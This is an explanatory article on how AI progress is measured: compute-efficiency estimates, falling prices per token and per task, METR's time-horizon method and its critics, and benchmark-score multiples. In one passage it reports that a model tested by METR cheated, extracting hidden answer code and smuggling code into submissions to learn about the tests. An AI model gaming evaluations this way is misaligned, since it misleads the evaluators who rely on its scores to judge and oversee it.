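Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold a year. They fitted a statistical model to published results, rather than retraining old models, and used it to divide the improvement between more compute and better methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) puts the total reduction they estimated at roughly 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023, an average of about 2.5-fold a year.

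Dividing the improvement in this way is difficult because the developers with the most compute also tend to use the newest methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an argument by Whitfill that correcting for this may lower the estimate by about a factor of ten. The remaining 2,200-fold gain would still mean the compute required halved every year, or fell about a thousandfold per decade.

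In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and other colleagues estimated a faster rate, about sixfold a year, from models' results on many tests. Their range runs from a factor of 1 (no progress) to 50 (a hundredfold saving in 14 months), so the estimate is too imprecise to support strong conclusions.

The highest figures come from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that works on AI risk. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* groups models by ability and tracks how little compute later models need to reach each group. The median saving is 16-fold a year. The average, taken on a logarithmic scale, is higher, at about 57-fold, because compute fell extremely quickly for some groups. Leaving out some data points lowers the average to 44-fold but does not change the median.

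These studies partly measure different things. Ho's 2024 estimate concerns how well a model predicts text, while the later studies use test scores, which developers can also raise after the main training run, for example with extra training in mathematics. Developers who are catching up have a further advantage, because they already know the achievement is possible and can train a small model on a large one's answers. The compute used to train the large model does not count towards the small one's total.

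Missing data can also exaggerate the catch-up rate. In the MIRI team's data, xAI's Grok 3 counts as the first model at its level of ability, because there is no good estimate of the compute used for OpenAI's o1. The team thinks o1 reached that level earlier and plausibly used less compute. If so, the compute needed to reach that level started lower and fell less steeply than the data indicates.

### Testing one innovation at a time

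Experiments avoid some of these problems. In an ablation, researchers remove one feature from a model, retrain it and measure how much performance it loses. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes many such tests on language models. Improvements used together saved less compute than multiplying their separate savings would suggest. For example, two changes that each halve the compute on their own would cut it to a quarter together if they were independent, but if both correct the same fault, the second may add almost nothing.

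The same experiments compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. They tested an earlier hypothesis that the gain from changing designs depends on the size of the training run, and found that it does. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the error of each design falls as a power of compute C, measured in units that make the designs equally good at C = 1:

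older design: error = C^(−0.05)

newer design: error = C^(−0.06)

If the older design uses C units of compute, the newer one needs C^(5/6) units to match it. When the older design uses a million units, the newer one needs 100,000, a tenfold reduction. When the older one uses a trillion, the newer one needs 10 billion, a hundredfold reduction. The same change in design therefore reduces compute by a larger factor at larger scales.

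Some of the measured progress in methods may therefore come from larger training runs. Someone who trains a small model would save much less than the published rates suggest. Multiplying a growth rate for compute by a separate one for efficiency would also be misleading, since efficiency gains partly depend on compute. There is no single figure for how much methods have improved, because the measured rate depends on which older method is used as the starting point.

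### Altman's tenfold fall in price

People who use AI usually pay for each token that a model reads or writes. In February 2025, Sam Altman claimed that a given level of AI becomes about ten times cheaper every year. At that rate, the price would fall a hundredfold in two years. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the passage, in which Altman contrasts this rate with the version of Moore's law that has a doubling every 18 months.

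His example was a fall of about 150 times in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. That would be more than 40-fold a year, much faster than his own rule. But OpenAI's launch prices for input fell only sixfold, from $30 per million tokens for GPT-4 to $5 for GPT-4o. A factor of 150 fits the smaller GPT-4o mini better. Its input price was $0.15, 200 times less than GPT-4's, and its output price was $0.60, 100 times less than GPT-4's $60.

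Other data support the rule better than his example does. According to Stanford's AI Index, as reported in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, the price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, a drop of over 280-fold in 23 months, or about 19-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports a drop of more than tenfold at equal performance between April 2023 and March 2025. That figure is a minimum, and on its own it is consistent with a rate as low as 3.3-fold a year.

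The rate at which prices fall each year varies widely with the level of ability. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) lists the main estimates. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI found that prices fell by a factor of between nine and 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. Guido Appenzeller of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found a fall of about tenfold a year in 2024, and Gundlach and colleagues found one of five to ten times a year in *The Price of Progress* (2025). Altman's figure of tenfold a year is at the top of Gundlach's range and near the bottom of Epoch AI's. It is a reasonable round number for how fast the price of the cheapest way to reach an existing level falls, but nobody has shown that every ability gets cheaper at that rate.

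### The price of a finished task

A lower price per token does not always make the work cheaper, because models differ in how many tokens they use:

price of a task = price per token × tokens used

If one model costs a tenth as much per token as another but generates 20 times as many tokens, it costs twice as much per task. This became important with reasoning models, which generate long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

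The price of a task matters more to most buyers, and Emberson and Roodman (2026) measured it for Epoch AI in *The plunging price of thought*. They used five tests covering mathematics, science and games of skill. For each score, they found the cheapest model that could reach it at each date, accounting for the number of tokens the model used. Since 2023 the cost of a given score has fallen about 47% per quarter. At that rate, the cost after a year is 0.53^4 ≈ 0.08 of the original, a fall of about 13-fold.

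Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at the level of a doctorate. OpenAI's o3 reached a score of 75% in January 2025 for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for about $0.0004, roughly 725 times less. The 75% is an adjusted score that gives no credit for guessing. With four options, guessing alone gets 25% right, so the real share of correct answers is

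25% + 0.75 × 75% = 81.25%

The price in this example fell much faster than average, since a 13-fold annual fall would have made the questions only about 47 times cheaper in 18 months. The rate also varies by test. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese article on the study, gives quarterly falls of 39% to 43% for games, or about 7-fold to 10-fold a year, and 50% to 52% for mathematics, or about 16-fold to 19-fold a year.

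*Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* found even faster falls in cost on programming tests. It tracks the cost of reaching scores from 5% to 85% on a test called WeirdML, and a halving every two months is a 64-fold fall per year. On a second test, Aider Polyglot, the estimate depended on how the line was fitted to the data. Treating all the scatter as error in the costs gave a halving time of 2.43 months (about a 31-fold fall per year), treating it as error in the dates gave 1.03 months (about 3,200-fold), and a compromise gave 1.41 months (about 365-fold). Costs clearly fell, but the series is too short and scattered to establish the rate.

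*The price of AI is crashing* (Martindale, 2026), an article in Tom's Hardware, described the fall in AI's price that Epoch AI measured as faster than Moore's law. Epoch AI's study compares AI with computing from 1940 to 2001, when the price of a given amount of computing fell by a factor of 1.51 each year. The price of reaching a given test score falls by a factor of 13 each year, which the study describes as six times as fast because the logarithm of 13 is about six times that of 1.51. At these rates, the price of computing halved every 20 months, and the price of reaching a given test score halves about every three. But the AI figure covers only three years, while the computing figure covers six decades. Pplware adds that the other technologies in the comparison have market prices for fairly uniform products, while the AI series combines many services that keep changing.

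Most buyers will not save this much, because the method assumes that customers switch to the cheapest suitable model as soon as it appears, and few do. The measured price can also fall when developers train a cheap model specifically for the tests. If such a model did well on GPQA Diamond, it would set a record low price for that score even if it were useless to a working chemist.

### Prices across the whole market

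Zhu estimated how prices changed for models in general, instead of following the cheapest one. The study covers January 2025 to July 2026 and combines thousands of list prices with a scale of capability that Zhu built from test scores. A regression then relates the two:

log(price per token) = constant + β × capability + month effect

β is how much buyers pay for extra capability. The month effect is how much dearer or cheaper a model of the same capability is in that month. Following each model's own price would miss most of the change, since companies rarely cut the price of an existing model. They usually release a better one at a similar price.

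Zhu's main estimate is that the price of a given capability fell 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. At that rate, the price halves about every 16 months and falls 164-fold in a decade, which is far slower than Altman's rule and close to the hundredfold claim. Among models above the median capability of January 2025, the lowest price per token fell slightly more slowly, by 37% a year, or almost exactly a hundredfold per decade.

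The match is probably a coincidence. Half of the total fall came in two months of 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026. Zhu also gives a rarely used listing as much weight as a popular one. For 56 models with usage data in 2025, the price fell about 7-fold a year with equal weights and 22-fold when Zhu weighted each model by its share of tokens. That subset agrees much better with Altman, though it covers only models on one marketplace.

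The estimate also depends on the spacing of the capability scale. Six of the ten tests that anchor the scale showed signs that some models may have seen the questions in training. Removing those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but under one way of handling measurement error it reduced the estimated annual fall from 59% to 32%. Across all of Zhu's main variants, the rate ranges from about 30-fold to 7,300-fold per decade. A study that records only whether a model reached a fixed score avoids this problem because it does not use the distances between scores.

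Zhu measures the price per token across the market since 2025, while Epoch AI measures the lowest price of a task since 2023, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Zhu also tried to estimate the price per task, but had token counts only from the summer of 2026 and had to apply them to earlier months. The results could not show whether the price per task had risen or fallen, and Zhu withdrew an earlier version's per-task finding. The data covered only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's record prices, too few to test the 13-fold rate.

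### Cheaper to buy or cheaper to run

A price can fall because running the model costs less or because the seller accepts a smaller profit. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* points out that price cuts from competition will stop once the price reaches the competitive level, while technical progress could continue for longer. To separate the two effects, the article looks at open models, which any company with suitable computers can run. Competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them, and the article uses the lowest price any provider charges for each model.

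Cheaper hardware accounts for another part of the fall in price. Epoch AI puts the annual improvement in the price-performance of chips at a factor of 1.49. Dividing a five- to tenfold fall in price by 1.49 leaves a factor of about 3.4 to 6.7 for better methods, smaller models and lower profits combined.

A price cut in July 2026 shows how far price and cost can diverge. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced that Luna, the model in Epoch AI's example, would cost 80% less, a fivefold fall in one day. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the company said that more efficient software had cut its serving costs by 20%. That saving alone would have lowered Luna's price from $1 per million input tokens to $0.80, but the new price was $0.20. OpenAI may have made other savings that it did not describe. If it did not, most of the cut came out of its profit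 margin, and it cannot make many more cuts that way.

Emberson and Roodman found that the cost of reaching a given score falls by an average of 66% per quarter when a model first reaches it, but by only 32% per quarter two years later, a slowdown from about 75-fold to 5-fold a year. This pattern would fit falling profits. They suggest that the first company to offer a new level of ability can charge extra until competitors arrive, though they did not test this. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* sensibly concludes that the cost of producing such an ability need not fall as fast as its price.

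### How long a hundredfold fall takes

For a cost that falls by the same factor every year,

years to a hundredfold fall = 2 / log₁₀(annual factor)

because the logarithm of 100 is 2.

| What became cheaper | Annual factor | Time to a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to match AlexNet, 2012–2019 (OpenAI) | 1.7 | 8.9 years |
| Price per token across the market, 2025–2026 (Zhu) | 1.7 | 9.0 years |
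| Compute for a language model (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 3 | 4.2 years |
| Compute for a level of test performance (Ho and colleagues, 2025) | 6 | 2.6 years |
| Using a given level of AI (Altman's claim) | 10 | 2.0 years |
| Lowest price of a task (Emberson and Roodman) | 13 | 1.8 years |
| Compute for catching up, median (MIRI team) | 16 | 1.7 years |

All these central estimates are faster than a hundredfold per decade, though two are only slightly faster. The prices for GPT-3.5's level of ability and for a fixed level on GPQA Diamond have already fallen a hundredfold. But the fastest rates can't last ten years for the same ability. At 13-fold a year, a question that cost 30 cents would cost about two trillionths of a dollar after a decade. With electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and a chip that uses a trillionth of a joule per operation, that would pay for about 80 million operations,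 only enough for a model with 40 million parameters to process a single token.

### Old abilities and new ones

The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, describes the trend as "Smarter and cheaper". Prices for a fixed level of ability can show only that models are getting cheaper. The 30 cents that bought one answer from o3 now buys about 725 answers from Luna, with the same share correct. This is a large gain for someone with many questions. If the model gets a particular question wrong, asking it 725 times helps only if the right answer sometimes appears and the user can recognise it.

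Cheaper computing can still improve results. In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier explains that reasoning models become more accurate on many tasks as users spend more on running them. A saving on each token can therefore pay for longer reasoning. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that relying on longer reasoning makes progress expensive, because users have to pay for the extra computing each time they run the model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues in response that the burden may not last, since the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls so quickly.

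The reply also accepts that price is a limited measure of progress. Further training has allowed models to do some tasks that earlier models could not do, however much computing they used to answer. The price of such a task goes from infinite to high, and no annual factor can express that change. OpenAI's study of image classifiers has the same limitation, because it starts from AlexNet's accuracy and so leaves out the advance that AlexNet made. Hernandez and Brown thought that new abilities generally account for more of the conceptual progress in AI than the later gains in efficiency.

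## Timed tasks and results in real work

New abilities have to be measured by something other than price. The best-known measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and finds how long a task can be before a model usually fails at it. By this measure, leading models improved about ninetyfold between March 2023 and November 2025.

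The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares METR's chart with Moore's law. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that Moore's law concerns a physical quantity that people can measure directly, while METR's figures are statistical estimates that depend on the choice of tasks and on how METR fits its curves.

### How METR measures a time horizon

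A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method of measurement.

1. METR collects tasks with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. The set it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take seconds and the longest about 30 hours.
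2. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times.
3. METR gives the model tools and the same instructions, and lets it try each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, and reads off the length at which the chance is 50%.
5. METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates and fits a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

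The people METR hires have about five years' experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR has no valid human times for 29% of the tasks, so it uses an expert's estimate for those.

The curve in the fourth step is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the model completes the task and t is the time a human takes. A higher α means a more capable model, and β shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

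GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is an example. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, reports METR's first estimates, which give GPT-5 a 50% chance of completing a task that takes 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% chance for one that takes 25 minutes. These two points imply that β is about 0.56, so each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of success by 0.57. The same curve gives GPT-5 a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

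The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how long a model works on its own. When a model succeeds, it is typically several times faster than a person. METR doesn't use release dates to estimate horizons, so the exponential trend is a finding and not a result of the method.

### Ninetyfold in 32 months

METR (2026) published new estimates in January, when it enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. The table gives some of them, with their 95% intervals:

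| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Interval | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 | 17 times |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 | 35 times |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 | 61 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 | 91 times |

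A 91-fold rise in 32 months is 6.5 doublings, or about one every five months. The intervals allow for a rise as small as 25-fold, from the top of GPT-4's interval to the bottom of Opus 4.5's, or as large as 456-fold, from the bottom of GPT-4's to the top of Opus 4.5's. Either extreme would require both estimates to be far off, in opposite directions.

METR's doubling times depend on the starting year and on the set of tasks:

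| Period | Set of tasks | Doubling time | Time to a hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | Original | 196 days | 3.6 years |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 3.0 years |
| Since 2023 | Enlarged | 131 days | 2.4 years |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | 2.0 years |
| Since 2024 | Enlarged | 89 days | 1.6 years |

Kwa and colleagues first estimated the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months. At that rate, a hundredfold rise takes just under four years. All these rates are far faster than a hundredfold per decade.

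The new tasks shortened the measured doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131 because they changed the estimates for individual models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The measured doubling time therefore depends on the tasks as well as the models.

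In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. If Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20% and GPT-4's didn't change, the rise from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 would be 73-fold instead of 91-fold. The doubling time would lengthen only from 4.9 months to 5.2.

*WeirdML time horizons* finds a similar rate on WeirdML, the programming test from the earlier comparison of prices, with the horizon doubling every 4.8 months. It rises from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, or 95-fold in 32 months. However, language models predicted the human times, because the author could not afford to pay people to do the tasks. The agreement between the two series is encouraging, but predicted times are much weaker evidence than measured ones.

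### Too few long tasks

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it difficult to set an upper limit on the model's ability. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings, which is about two years of progress at one doubling every seven months.

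Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. For these reasons, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She still concluded that her forecasts for software engineering, then less than two months old, had been much too low.

METR accepts the objection. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The chart therefore shows that models kept improving in early 2026 but can't show how fast.

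Cheating can also make a model's time horizon hard to measure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests. Its estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored these attempts. METR believes the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

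METR had more varied tests by the autumn. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks. One required the model to speed up the training of a small language model on a limited budget, and another tested its reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially.

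The models did worse where the work required judgment. They did not match people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models had improved at designing tests, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for models such as Opus 5.5. But Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks of this kind to remain hard to establish.

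### Half the time, and mostly in software

The psychologist Gary Marcus considers a 50% success rate a low bar. He argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the main weakness of these models is unreliability, which a 50% horizon does not address. Horizons are much shorter at 80%. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, compared with 137 minutes at 50%, and Claude Mythos Preview's was about four hours. METR does not report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% gives a horizon of about half a minute.

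METR replies that horizons at 50% and 80% have grown at similar rates. If the 80% horizon stays at about a fifth of the 50% horizon, both take the same time to grow a hundredfold. Marcus's objection therefore applies more to what the models can do today than to how fast they are improving.

Near its 50% horizon, a model also tends to succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. In 83% of cases, a model either passed every attempt at a task or failed every attempt, compared with the 60% they would expect if attempts were independent. Someone who learns which tasks a model handles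 can therefore get better than 50% reliability, but only on those tasks.

Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) offers a simple explanation for why success falls with length. Suppose that a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task. Its success rate then halves over a fixed length, like the amount of a radioactive substance:

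p = 0.5^(t / 50% horizon)

This rule puts the 80% horizon at 32% of the 50% horizon, or 44 minutes for GPT-5. The actual figure is lower, at 25 minutes, probably in part because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. If a model fails a few short tasks every time, its success rate reaches 80% only at a much shorter task length.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticises the tasks themselves as contrived, because they are scored automatically, involve no other people or AI systems and carry few penalties for mistakes. He also considers the group of human testers too small and too biased. METR agrees that its tasks are much cleaner than most real work, and found that models do worse on messier ones. It also thinks its figures for how long the tasks take people are probably too high, because the testers lack the background knowledge of someone who does the job every day.

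If the testers took twice as long as they should on every task, all the horizons would double but the 91-fold rise would stay the same. The growth rate is wrong only if the error changes with task length. That is plausible, since the testers' lack of background may add more time to a long project than to a short exercise, and the times for most of the longest tasks are estimates.

The software study covered a narrow range of subjects, so METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers other kinds of work, such as self-driving and using a computer. METR found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons, and it expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Much of the data was less reliable than the software study's.

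In some fields, the length of a task is a poor guide to whether a model can do it. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak connection for questions about videos. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that the time humans need poorly predicts AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A weak connection means a small β, which makes the horizon very sensitive to changes in ability. If a new model has 50% better odds of success on every task, its horizon is 1.6 times as long with GPT-5's β of 0.56, but 17 times as long with a β of 0.1. A hundredfold rise in the horizon in such a field could therefore reflect a small gain in ability.

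### A hundred times as long, a hundred times as capable?

A task of 100 minutes is a hundred times as long as a task of one minute, but the minutes describe the task and not the model. Take two models with horizons of one minute and 100 minutes, both with GPT-5's β:

| Task | Model with a 1-minute horizon | Model with a 100-minute horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 50% succeed | 98% succeed |
| 100 minutes | 2% succeed | 50% succeed |

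The better model is about twice as likely to complete the short task and 22 times as likely to complete the long one. Its odds of success are 43 times as high on both. They would be a hundred times as high only if doubling a task's length halved the odds of success. A hundredfold longer horizon therefore corresponds to several different ratios of ability, just as a gain in chess rating does.

METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models by replacing log₂(t) in the formula with a flexible curve fitted to the data. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most task lengths, but two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the models. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both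 are tenfold gains.

This matters for the ninetyfold rise because the rise starts from GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes. About 3.1 of the 6.5 doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 fall below 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly more difficult. The flexible curve also predicted results better than METR's formula did on tasks left out of the fitting, by all 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian tried. Most of the improvement in prediction came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

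Their analysis also supports METR in one respect. It scores each model's ability without converting the score into minutes, and the rescaled scores almost match METR's original chart, so the models' steady improvement does not depend on the doubtful conversion. But the scores are on an interval scale, where "a hundred times as capable" has no fixed meaning.

A longer horizon is also different from a larger amount of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could solve them in parallel. In a typical long task, such as debugging a complex system, each repair reveals problems that nobody could have known about beforehand. A model that can complete such a task saves a manager from dividing it into short pieces and checking each one. The value of this depends on the job, so it has to be measured in real work.

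### Research tasks at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has tracked how often its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, complete research work that its employees give them. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update, it estimated these success rates:

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

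In October the agents succeeded more often on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. The length of task they could complete about a quarter to a third of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months. If the mix of tasks stayed similar, that is at least as fast as METR's long-run trend.

However, performance is much lower than on METR's tests. OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, while METR had put the 50% horizon of a model from February at about 12 hours. Success also varied widely by type of work, from 79% on tasks that involved monitoring training runs to 35% on launching them and 25% on writing code to run trained models.

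The writer Ramez Naam thinks these data show that METR's chart greatly exaggerates what AI can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he calculates that models reach 80% success on tasks of only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons inferred from benchmark scores were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict, so the gap was widening.

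Part of the gap arises because METR's times come from people who are new to the task. Naam cites an estimate that a specialist could be as much as ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates of human time assume a specialist, this difference alone could reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold. METR also scores its tasks automatically, whereas a researcher at OpenAI may reject a result that runs correctly but doesn't help with the project.

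An 80% success rate is also hard to reach when some tasks fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. If 15% of requests are too ambiguous to complete or depend on broken tools, the model has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall (0.80 / 0.85 ≈ 0.94). If a fifth of requests were like this, it would have to complete all the rest. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards for such failures, but the size of the adjustment is uncertain. His calculation is good evidence that METR's horizons do not carry over to real research, but weaker evidence of how large the gap is.

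His claim about slower growth is also less certain than the gap. It covers four months at an 80% success rate, while OpenAI's figures for longer tasks show fast growth over seven months at lower success rates. Both can be true if the agents got better at difficult work but kept failing at some easy requests.

### More code and more finished work

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that, over six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks at OpenAI required at least one human intervention. Many of these tasks therefore saved less time than their length suggests.

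Even so, the use of agents has grown quickly. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every human workday (OpenAI, 2026). The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day, rising to $2,400 by October. But running time and spending are inputs, and as eWeek points out, OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times as much agent time produces 3.1 times as much research. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the available computing had also increased, so it is difficult to tell how much of the rise came from agents.

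In software, a large increase in activity can produce a much smaller increase in output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise correspondingly, which suggests that people did not use much more software.

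Amdahl's law, the rule that limits the gain from adding cores to a chip, suggests one reason. A release also requires people to decide what to build, review the code and test it. If coding takes up 36% of the work and becomes 2.8 times as fast while everything else stays the same, then the number of releases rises by 30%:

1 / (0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8) ≈ 1.3

The 36% is only the share that would fit these figures, and developers may also have written more code per release. But the calculation shows why a large improvement on coding tasks need not produce a similar improvement in finished software. Even if coding took no time, developers in this example could produce only 56% more releases.

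METR has also tried to measure the value of AI work in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI is better value. METR tested the metric on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two. It estimated that each further 1% gain in speed took people about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500.

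Six models then had up to $10,000 per attempt to improve on the volunteers' results. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%, and the highest expenditure horizon was $3,300. METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, and improvements are unusually hard to find in a program that volunteers have already made more than 20 times faster. Still, the test includes the costs of running the model and its experiments, which time horizons leave out.

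The broadest estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied internal data from August to October 2026 to examine how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news article, the main result was that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured by the company's own index of test scores. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty.

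Outsiders can't check this estimate properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The index also covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not cause the acceleration. However, Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it.

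Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls in October, they estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because people had given them little thought. It also noted that speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

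## Benchmark scores and combined indexes

Companies usually announce a new AI model with a list of benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and the result is usually a percentage. Percentages make it easy to rank models, but they do not show how many times better one model is than another. Some researchers combine many benchmarks into one index. This index can track progress for longer, but its points have no natural unit either.

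### One improvement, several multiples

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The games come without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by experimenting. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, at least two people solved each game on their first attempt, usually out of about ten who tried it.

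The best model at the launch was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.5% according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on the standard set-up for comparing models from different companies. There are at least three ways to express this improvement as a multiple:

| Reading | March 2026 | September 2026 | Change |
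|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.5% | 62.7% | 125 times as high |
| Odds (the score divided by the rest) | 0.005 | 1.68 | About 330 times as high |
| Shortfall from a perfect score | 99.5% | 37.3% | 2.7 times as low |

By the first two readings, the models improved more than a hundredfold in six months. By the third, they did not even improve threefold.

The odds and the shortfall are only loose readings, because the score is not the share of games solved. It also depends on how many moves the model needs, as ARC Prize explains in its documentation:

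level score = (typical person's moves / model's moves)²

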